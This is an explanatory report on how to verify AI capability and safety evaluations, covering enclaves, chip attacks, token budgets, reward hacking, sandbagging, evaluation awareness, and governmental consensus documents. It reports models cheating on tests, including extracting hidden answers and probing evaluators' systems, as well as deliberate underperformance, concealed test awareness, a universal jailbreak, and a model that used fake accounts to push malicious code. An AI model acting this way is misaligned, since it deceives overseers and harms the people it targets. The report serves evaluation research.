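The consequences of an attack depend on what it exposes. The Spectre and Foreshadow attacks make a processor reveal protected memory, and Plundervolt changes the processor's voltage to cause errors that can leak keys. If an attack exposed the weights, the developer would lose its secrets, but the score would still be true. If it exposed the chip's signing key, the attacker could skip the test and sign a statement that a model solved 12 exercises. The chip maker could do the same, because it certifies the keys.

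Chip makers can fix some of these weaknesses with updates. An attestation includes the version of the chip's firmware, so outsiders can reject results from a version with known faults. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that anyone faking the result would have to defeat all of them. But each chip would then hold the weights and questions, and a weakness in any one chip could expose both.

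This is probably good enough for an independent auditor's evaluation of a company if a third party runs the servers. A company that wanted a low score would have easier ways to get one than attacking a chip, such as training the model to fail.

### Knowing what the agreed code does

A measurement identifies a piece of software but doesn't show what the software does. To find out, outsiders need the source code and proof that the program in the enclave came from it. The best solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. One honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. In the Gemini trial, outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not reproduce the build, because it required private signing keys.

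The measurements also have to cover everything that affects the result. Gloria Z cites a security audit of WhatsApp's enclave system by the firm Trail of Bits, which found that incomplete measurements were a source of vulnerabilities. If the hacking test read its time limit from an unmeasured settings file, for example, the staff could reduce the limit from ten minutes to one without changing the attestation.

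The code that runs the model needs the same scrutiny as the test code. A developer could load the right weights and add a hidden instruction telling the model to give up early. OpenMined's list of approved functions would not prevent this, because it only stops the code from sending data out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes comparing fingerprints of the weights and code used in the test with fingerprints of those in public use.

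### Tests that need live tools

Multiple-choice tests suit an enclave because everything they need fits inside it. The hacking test also needs practice computers, and whoever runs them could fake their replies, which is also a problem with zero-knowledge proofs. If the practice computers are outside the enclave, their owner can also see the exercises. They could instead run in enclaves of their own, and each enclave could check the other's attestation before exchanging data.

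That would not work for tools that send data outside the enclave, such as a web search or another company's AI model, because no attestation covers what comes back. The evaluator could record web pages in advance and load them into the enclave, but the model could then search only those pages.

Approving the code in advance is also harder for open-ended tests. During elicitation, an evaluator will change the prompts and tools many times and may want to train the model further. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves could support such work, but they expect that specifying which code is allowed and what the evaluator may see will be complicated. They think sending inspectors to a data centre that both sides trust is better in some cases.

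Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of advanced hacking models safer. If a model tampered with its harness, the measurements would no longer match and the enclave would stop immediately. However, the measurements describe the software as it was when it loaded, and Gloria Z warns that they don't automatically cover later changes. Engineers would have to add checks that run throughout the test.

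### Evaluations between rival states

Governments might want to check each other's models, for example under a treaty that limits dangerous abilities. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the security side of such checks was "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations". But they warned that existing chips may not be secure enough, because a state has far more money and expertise for attacking them than a company does. They estimated that a reliable way to show that the tested and deployed models are the same would take one to four years to develop.

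A government could pressure a chip manufacturer in its own country to hand over keys or build in a secret weakness, and its rival would have no good way to find out. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on manufacturers from one country, and considers the difficulty of inspecting hardware the biggest problem with enclaves. Open chip designs would help, and some commercial products already use them, but outsiders would still need to know that the factory had followed the design.

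*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device for this situation, called a flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold an AI chip and a second processor, which would see all data entering and leaving the chip and could sign statements about the chip's work without revealing the details. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. All the designs would be public, and the countries involved would monitor production.

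With such devices, a country could show that its model had scored below an agreed limit without revealing the model. The devices could also test a model regularly during training and stop the training if the model exceeded the limit. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure than the full design. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could develop and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

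*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also finds workable ways to verify agreements between states. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, until better hardware is available, inspectors could watch the other country's staff run the tests, or both countries could use a data centre they trust. Inspectors would need enough access to be sure they were seeing the right model, and each country would worry about what else the other's inspectors might learn.

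Even a perfectly secure device would certify only what the model did in the test. Petrie and colleagues say that making evaluations reliable is a very difficult open problem when a developer may have trained its model to underperform. A flexHEG might be able to show that no such training took place, but they think this would be hard without revealing how the developer trained the model.

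## What real evaluations show about correctly run tests that mislead

Suppose an enclave or a proof has established that the staff tested the released version, ran all 200 exercises once and scored them as specified. The model solved 12, and the developer wants to conclude that customers can't use it for serious cyberattacks. Whether the score supports that conclusion is a question of validity, and several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 produced genuine scores that could easily have misled a reader.

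### How far the budget moves a score

The hacking test allows ten minutes per exercise. Evaluators often set such limits in tokens instead. Until late 2025, a higher limit rarely changed the result, because models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by the institute and a security company, Irregular, in which newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. They solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

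UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on a range by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. One range, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that no tested model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions.

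The institute found that success rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. It illustrates this with a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If the model in the hacking test gained as much, doubling its budget would raise its score from 6% to about 11%, above the danger threshold.

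Larger token budgets are affordable at first. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's runs averaged about $10 each, so running 200 similar exercises once would cost around $2,000. But if each doubling of the budget adds the same gain, each gain costs twice as much as the one before, and there is no obvious budget at which to stop.

A larger budget doesn't improve results on every task. The Decoder reports that on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. The institute now tests models at several budgets to find where the gains stop. A specification could require the same, but on the cyber range performance had not levelled off even at 100 million tokens.

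### Matching the test to the claim

The harness can affect results as much as the budget does. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long run so that the model can keep working. UK AISI also used compaction in its large-budget tests, and could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the harness and how much from the models.

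OpenAI's playbook argues that the right harness depends on which of three kinds of claim the evaluation is meant to support. For a claim about what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness and the budget a capable user would spend. For a comparison between models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness or a set chosen in advance. For a claim that safeguards hold, they should mount the strongest attack a realistic attacker could manage.

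UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards shows how much effort the last kind of claim takes. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that repeatedly inserted the pattern during long tasks. Testers who tried only simple prompts could have overestimated the safeguards.

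If a model is still improving when the budget runs out, OpenAI says the report should call the score a lower bound. The developer in the hacking example could then say only that the model can solve at least 6% of the exercises, which doesn't support the claim that it solves fewer than 10%. The advice may also suit OpenAI, since stronger harnesses make its models look more capable in comparisons, but UK AISI's measurements support it too.

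A later version of a model may pass a test that an earlier version failed. UK AISI reports that the newer of two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

### Scores that depend on someone's judgement

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures length by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators run each task six times and fit a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

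p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how quickly p falls as t increases, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

Before fitting the curve, METR looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. The first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours after the reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking.

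The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
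| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof could certify any of the three figures, because each follows from the same transcripts under a different rule. The rule can be specified in advance, but people still have to decide which runs involved cheating. Counting those runs as failures could also understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

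UK AISI looked for cheating in cyber tests much like the hacking exercises. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer it was running on. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. For its published results, AISI has people review transcripts, and it says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has gone unnoticed.

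Outsiders therefore need the transcripts, and time to read them, before they can rely on a score. Transcripts can also expose broken tasks. UK AISI's staff had accidentally made one exercise impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A program that checked only for the hidden string would have recorded an ordinary failure and missed some of the most worrying evidence in the test.

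OpenAI lists wrong answer keys, missing files and unreliable tools among the common faults in evaluations. In a test for dangerous capabilities, these faults usually make the model look safer, as do refusals to attempt a task. Contamination, where the model has seen the tasks or can look up the answers, makes it look more dangerous. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on cybersecurity contests, because METR has few long tasks and their descriptions are public. The post gives no evidence that any developer has done this.

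### When a model recognises the test

Someone with the tasks, the transcripts and enough time can find most of these faults. It is much harder to find out whether a model behaves differently because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, a test, and sandbagging means that it deliberately underperforms on one. A model that recognised the hacking test and sandbagged could, with the same weights, solve 12 exercises for the evaluators and 31 for a customer.

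Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged, underperforming to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The scenarios were artificial, and the goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced its behaviour.

Apollo later gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform. The model could tell that high scores might block its release or lead to training that removed its abilities. According to OpenAI's playbook, it still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, which record what it wrote while working out its answers. The traces showed moderate or strong signs that the model suspected an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of comparison samples.

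GPT-5.5 may have behaved well because it does not sandbag or because it recognised that its honesty was being tested, and its answers would be the same in either case.

A calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is a sandbagger, and assumes that a sandbagger underperforms in 95% of the tests it doesn't recognise and performs well in all those it does, while other models always perform well. If the model could not have recognised the test, one good result lowers the 20% to about 1%. If it had a 52% chance of recognising the test, the figure falls only to about 12%. If it was certain to recognise the test, the figure stays at 20%.

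The other 48% of Apollo's samples ought to help, because GPT-5.5 answered almost all of those correctly too. But they help only if a model that recognises a test says so in its reasoning, and there are signs that newer models may not. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which changed who the user appeared to be but kept the tasks the same. Models gave slightly more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning, but this was no longer visible in newer ones.

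Apollo raised the same doubt about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning mentioned tests less often than before. In a statement quoted by Forkast, Apollo said that the model could be less aware of being tested, or that "this awareness is less visible to evaluators". The statement leaves both explanations open, though Forkast concludes that the model had learned not to reveal its awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

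Even when a model writes out plenty of reasoning, it can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that one experimental model wrote so elaborately about how a task might be graded that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo said it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, partly because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong. Chinese models show evaluation awareness too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for it.

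### Does awareness change what a model does?

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does elsewhere. Two experiments from November 2026 looked for a difference in behaviour.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Adding the line cut the rate of cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The study took a few days and covered a single task, and the post calls its findings very tentative.

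The other experiment comes from OpenAI. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which a model had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect. Correct and false descriptions of that purpose moved performance in opposite directions.

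The two findings are more compatible than they first appear. The line added for Fable 5.2 also described what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked by revealing the test's purpose, not only by announcing a test. If results depend on what the model guesses the purpose to be, a score can be too high or too low, and outsiders can't correct it by adding a fixed margin for awareness.

Developers and evaluators can disagree about the effect of test awareness even when they have studied the same models. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

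Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think that nothing was real.

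Showing that a model does not sandbag is much harder. To know that 12 was less than the model's best, evaluators need a better result from the same model. If they try other prompts, harnesses or further training and still get 12, the model may be weak, or it may still be sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading reasoning traces, so there would be less evidence if models stopped writing readable reasoning.

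Careful evaluators word their findings to allow for the possibility that a test misled them. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. METR was somewhat reassured by the same model's obvious misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

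### Which claims survive without inside access

In 2024, before most of this evidence appeared, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who see only outputs can miss failures their inputs don't trigger, and that access to a model's internals, training and documentation would let them search more thoroughly. Apollo Research now adds that more capable models will probably be better at concealing their evaluation awareness, which would make the problem hardest to detect in the models that matter most.

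This argument does not refute claims that a model can do something. Mythos Preview completed the attack in "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, which shows that it can do so, whatever it believed about the test. Someone has to read the transcripts to rule out cheating, but this doesn't require access to the weights. The same is true of a successful jailbreak, which proves that the safeguards can fail.

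Comparisons under a fixed set-up are also still valid, as long as readers don't extend them to other set-ups. When METR changed its tasks and software, it retested models under the new set-up to keep the scores comparable. But newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones, so the gap between two models at 2.5 million tokens may be much wider at 50 million.

The argument is strongest against claims about the upper limit of what a model can do. "This model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" doesn't follow from 188 failures, because a bigger budget, a better harness or a model that refused less often might succeed. The results do support the narrower claim that the model solved 12 of the 200 exercises with this harness and ten minutes for each. The claim in the example specification is nearly that narrow, and a developer could honestly support it.

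Inside access would not establish a true upper limit either. An evaluator who can train the model further may overcome sandbagging and get a higher score, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out that a higher score is possible. The score also still depends on the budget and harness, even when the evaluator can see the weights.

Black-box tests do worst on claims about hidden dispositions, such as "the model will not deceive its users". OpenAI's playbook does not cover these claims and says that more work is needed on how to test them. Even here, outputs and inside access are hard to separate. The 52% figure for GPT-5.5 came from the model's written reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues include in their lowest access level, along with black-box access. A developer can release this reasoning without exposing weights or activations. OpenAI has given it to METR and Apollo since GPT-5, but UK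 AISI did not have full access to it for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in its study of cheating.

### Access is not yet evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the main reply to the black-box argument in its title. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, because the auditor can't get anything done. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. According to Krywko, there is still no standard for a rigorous audit.

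Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows that much can remain unclear even with full access. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company published little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

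Even if an enclave let an auditor read activations without seeing the weights, the auditor would still need a reliable way to predict the model's behaviour from patterns inside it.

Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the organisation has since agreed to work inside OpenAI for six weeks and examine how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Merely confirming that OpenAI had run the tests correctly would not settle whether they are valid.

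Several of the checks that exposed the problems in these evaluations need only outputs. A specification could require scores at several budgets, a second run in which the model knows the purpose of the test, and a list of disqualified runs with the reasons. The developer could release these without giving anyone access to its systems. But comparing a test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, requires records of what customers' models did, which the developer holds.

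## Where surveys and joint statements find agreement and where they do not

An evaluator could test a model at several budgets and publish every disqualified run, but few will do so unless the field accepts that a good test requires both. In 2024, the leading developers acknowledged in the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that there was little scientific consensus on safety evaluations, and they offered their own advice as "preliminary thinking". Later attempts to establish what the field agrees on include a survey of people who work on evaluations and an effort by a network of government institutes.

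### The Delphi study

The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants rate a list of proposals, see a summary of everyone's ratings, and then rate the proposals again. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree.

A project called Evals-Consensus ran the study under a preregistered protocol and published its results in June 2026. The 121 participants came from four groups, including developers and industry, auditors, and safety institutes and regulators. They considered 32 evaluation practices and 109 more detailed sub-items over two rounds.

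They reached consensus on 27 of the practices (84%) but on only 73 of the sub-items (67%), so agreement was weaker on the details. This is a problem for outside checks, which depend on details. Two people can agree that evaluators should document their scoring and still disagree about whether the document must list every discarded run.

Evals-Consensus used consensus thresholds of 50% and 70%, both low for this kind of study. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a Delphi study on how to report research about scientific publications, required 80% and gives 75% as the usual figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, had a stricter rule for some questions: at least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% exactly on it. The studies used different scales, so their percentages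 aren't directly comparable. Still, a practice can pass a 50% threshold even if almost half the participants don't support it.

The project turned the results into guidance on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that individuals and organisations around the world signed a public statement in support. The newsletter presents this as a sign of support across sectors, but signing a general statement commits an organisation to much less than adopting each practice would.

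### The practices that divided the groups

The disagreements that matter most to an outsider are about what evaluators do before a run. Safety institutes and regulators wanted checks at this stage that outsiders could verify, but developers, industry and auditors did not.

In the hacking test, the company could provide such a check by publishing hashes of the specification and the model file before the first run.

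The time and effort required may explain some of the opposition, especially among auditors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), the guide to automated tests that governments issued in July, acknowledges that outside evaluators will often have limited resources. The two that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have had little time to get a plan approved. A plan fixed too early can also lock in a bad prompt or a faulty harness. But the effort required is a poor reason to oppose the simplest check, publishing a hash, which takes seconds.

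Incentives fit the pattern better. A developer that registers a test in public can't quietly repeat it, change its exclusion rules or drop it after a bad result. Auditors need developers' permission to work and may hesitate to demand something developers dislike. Regulators mostly read results that other people produce, so they would gain from the checks without paying for most of them. These motives are inferences from each group's position, and people may have had other reasons for their ratings.

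Some auditors may prefer deeper access, since an evaluator inside the company can see far more than a hash reveals. In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask every frontier company to embed independent evaluators.

An evaluator could remove part of the conflict by choosing when to commit. They could adjust the prompts and harness freely on one set of exercises, publish a hash of the final specification, and then run the remaining exercises. This would keep the flexibility needed for elicitation and still show that nobody changed the specification after seeing the final score.

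The groups also differ on data holdouts, which are tasks that an evaluator keeps back to guard against contamination or too much tuning. Holding tasks back leaves fewer for other purposes. Governments favor holdouts more firmly than the survey participants did. The International Network calls tuning a test on the same items used for the final score one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It recommends separate sets for tuning and for the final score, plus a third set of perhaps two to five items for trying things out by hand.

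The third source of division is piloting, which means running a small part of a test first to look for faults. A pilot might have caught the exercise that UK AISI's staff accidentally made impossible to solve. But an outsider may be unable to tell a pilot from a rehearsal. If the staff try 40 of the hacking exercises, see that the model solves six, and switch to a weaker harness before the run that counts, they can still truthfully call the 40 attempts a pilot.

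The International Network advises evaluators to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test. The labels help a team keep accurate records, but a dishonest team could relabel an unwelcome final run as debugging. A label is good evidence only if the staff commit to it before they know the result, and developers and auditors did not support that kind of check.

Published reports rarely contain enough information to settle such questions. Ghosh and colleagues, who include a member of Evals-Consensus, based their reporting scheme on 730 recommendations from 52 papers. The scheme covers advance protocols, holdouts and pilots, but their public database has no direct entries for advance commitments or pilot runs. The researchers included only items likely to appear in published material, because evaluators have tended not to adopt schemes that require extra paperwork.

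### How far the survey can be trusted

The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) invited readers to volunteer as participants through the project's website. People who volunteer for two rounds of questions about evaluation practice probably care more about it than most of their colleagues do. The ratings also do not reflect the views of people who declined, and an employee's rating does not bind the company.

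The groups were also small, with about 30 members each if they were equal in size. If 70% of the people in two sectors support a practice and a study draws 30 at random from each, the number of supporters in the two groups would still differ by six or more about one time in eight. A difference of six could put one group at 60% and the other at 80%, on opposite sides of the higher threshold. The participants weren't a random sample, so this is only a rough guide, but a narrow split between two groups would be weak evidence of a real disagreement.

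High ratings for a practice also don't mean that people follow it. Ghosh and colleagues compared cases in which a developer and an outside party had both reported a result. The outside parties provided 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers provided none. For the median benchmark in the database, the documentation covered 10.7% of the items the researchers looked for. Most of these reports came out before the Delphi results, so they can't show whether the new guidance will help.

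### What governments have agreed

The International Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 with representatives of industry and other technical organisations. In February they published eight areas of consensus and five open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as "preliminary".

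UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out both lists. Applied to the hacking test, their main points are these:

| Part of the test | What the members agree on | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evaluators state what they are testing for before they develop or run the test | Whether they also need a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm |
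| Set-up | The settings suit the purpose, whether that is the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use | Which measures to prioritise when time and money are short |
| Quality | Evaluators check for serious faults, for example by analysing transcripts | How many transcripts they need to read |
| Result | Evaluators report how uncertain the score is | Which score, with which margin of error, is low enough |
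| Report | Other people can in principle repeat the test, and non-specialists can follow the main findings | What to keep secret, and how flexible report templates should be |
| System | Evaluators test whole AI systems as well as models | How to do so |

The members' statement doesn't settle the number of transcripts or the acceptable score, though they did not list either among their open questions. They also agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere.

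The phrase "in principle" weakens the agreement on repeatability. If the 200 exercises are confidential and only the developer has the model, the test is still repeatable in principle because someone with both could repeat it, but no outsider could.

China is not a member of the Network, so the consensus covers only part of the world's frontier developers. NIST describes American participation partly as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government that members regard as a rival may be reluctant to accept the Network's methods, even if they are sound.

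### The July guidance and NIST AI 800-2

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, with industry and civil society present, and completed its first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a set of American practices for automated benchmark tests.

NIST released AI 800-2 for public comment early in 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary practices in three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guide refers readers to the draft for more detail at almost every step. The two documents therefore agree largely because the guide draws on the draft, so their agreement shouldn't count as two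 independent judgements.

The International Network asks evaluators to keep much of what an outsider would need to check their results, but it does not ask them to publish it. It recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its surroundings, along with the logs of any AI model that grades the answers. It also asks evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings.

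The guide has a similar gap on advance planning. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before work with the model begins. A company could do all of this internally, because the definition does not require a public timestamp or an outside witness. Readers would still have to trust the company about when it made the plan.

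One recommendation from the International Network could reduce an outside evaluator's independence. A fault in the service that runs a model can make the model perform worse than it should. To detect such faults, the Network tells evaluators to run their small exploratory set and see whether the results broadly match the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations. This is reasonable when the developer's scores are reliable, but circular when the evaluator is trying to check those scores.

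A handful of exercises would also reveal little. If the tested model solves 6% of the hacking exercises, it has a 73% chance of solving none of five. A model that solves 15.5%, like the released version in the earlier example, still has a 43% chance of solving none of them.

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is also narrow in scope. Its stated audience is third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, so developers testing their own models are not its main users. It leaves out the areas where a correct score is most likely to mislead: interpreting results, testing safeguards, studying whether AI helps people do harmful things, and testing how a model tends to behave.

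Individual members have since addressed some of the open questions in posts of their own. France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision that the test will inform, ask which results would change it, and begin with light tests, going deeper only if they find something. Singapore's AI Safety Institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic environments and measuring how a system reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. The Network has yet to turn these posts into common guidance. Its next document will emphasize agents, which would bring tests like the hacking exercises into its scope.

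### Canada's case for selective disclosure

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute says evaluators should be as open as possible by default and withhold specific information for specific reasons.

At a minimum, evaluators should report the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and other limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold datasets with dangerous content, techniques for bypassing safeguards, and test items that could end up in training data. If they keep a dataset secret, they should explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps provide artificial examples.

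ISED also separates three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result without being able to misuse it. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, can see more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings so that they can fix any weaknesses.

For the hacking test, the public would learn the score, the margin of error, the settings and how the exercises were chosen. A government institute could also read the exercises and transcripts. This is a workable compromise, but academics and campaign groups would usually see only what the public sees. They would know much more about the test than they do now, but would still have to rely on someone else to confirm the score.

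Canada does not list commercial secrecy as a reason for withholding information. This conflicts with the practice of developers such as Anthropic, which cited commercial sensitivity when it redacted METR's report. Canada doesn't explain how to resolve such a conflict, and under its principles the evaluator decides what to withhold. A developer testing its own model would therefore make that decision, even though it has the most to gain from a low score.

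Canada wants the amount of disclosure to reflect a system's risks, but tests for serious risks contain the most material that evaluators can't safely publish. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) has set up a working group on biological evaluations to produce voluntary guidance and reporting conventions. Its members will not exchange benchmark content, evaluation data, source code or non-public system configurations, so they may agree on how to describe a biological test without seeing one another's tests.

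ISED favours report templates but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming or hold back better methods. A flexible template also has a drawback for outsiders, because a developer can leave out an awkward detail and say it didn't apply.

### Agreement on conduct, not on what is enough

The documents don't share a definition of what they cover. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a developer's recommendations, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of specific capabilities. The International Network's guide deals mostly with capabilities and excludes propensity. The hacking test falls outside Anthropic's definition because it measures a capability, and outside the Network's guide because it uses an agent.

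Agreement is strongest on how to conduct and report a test. Most of the people and governments involved want evaluators to state their purpose in advance, describe their methods, keep good records and report uncertainty. They have not agreed on which tests a model must take, what score would show that it is safe enough to release, or what proof a developer must give that it reported the right run of the right model.

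A developer could therefore follow all the agreed practices in the hacking test, publish a careful report of 12 successes out of 200, and still disagree with a regulator about whether the model had passed. The surveys and joint statements would not settle that disagreement.

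## What companies, evaluators and governments have accepted in practice

Companies, evaluators and governments made several agreements in 2026, but they did not settle what score is good enough or what proof a developer must provide. Most of the agreements rely on inspection by outsiders to whom a company grants access. None of those described below requires a company to release its results in a form that anyone could check.

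### Levels of assurance

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. AVERI, the nonprofit that later tested Gemini inside an enclave, led the paper.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
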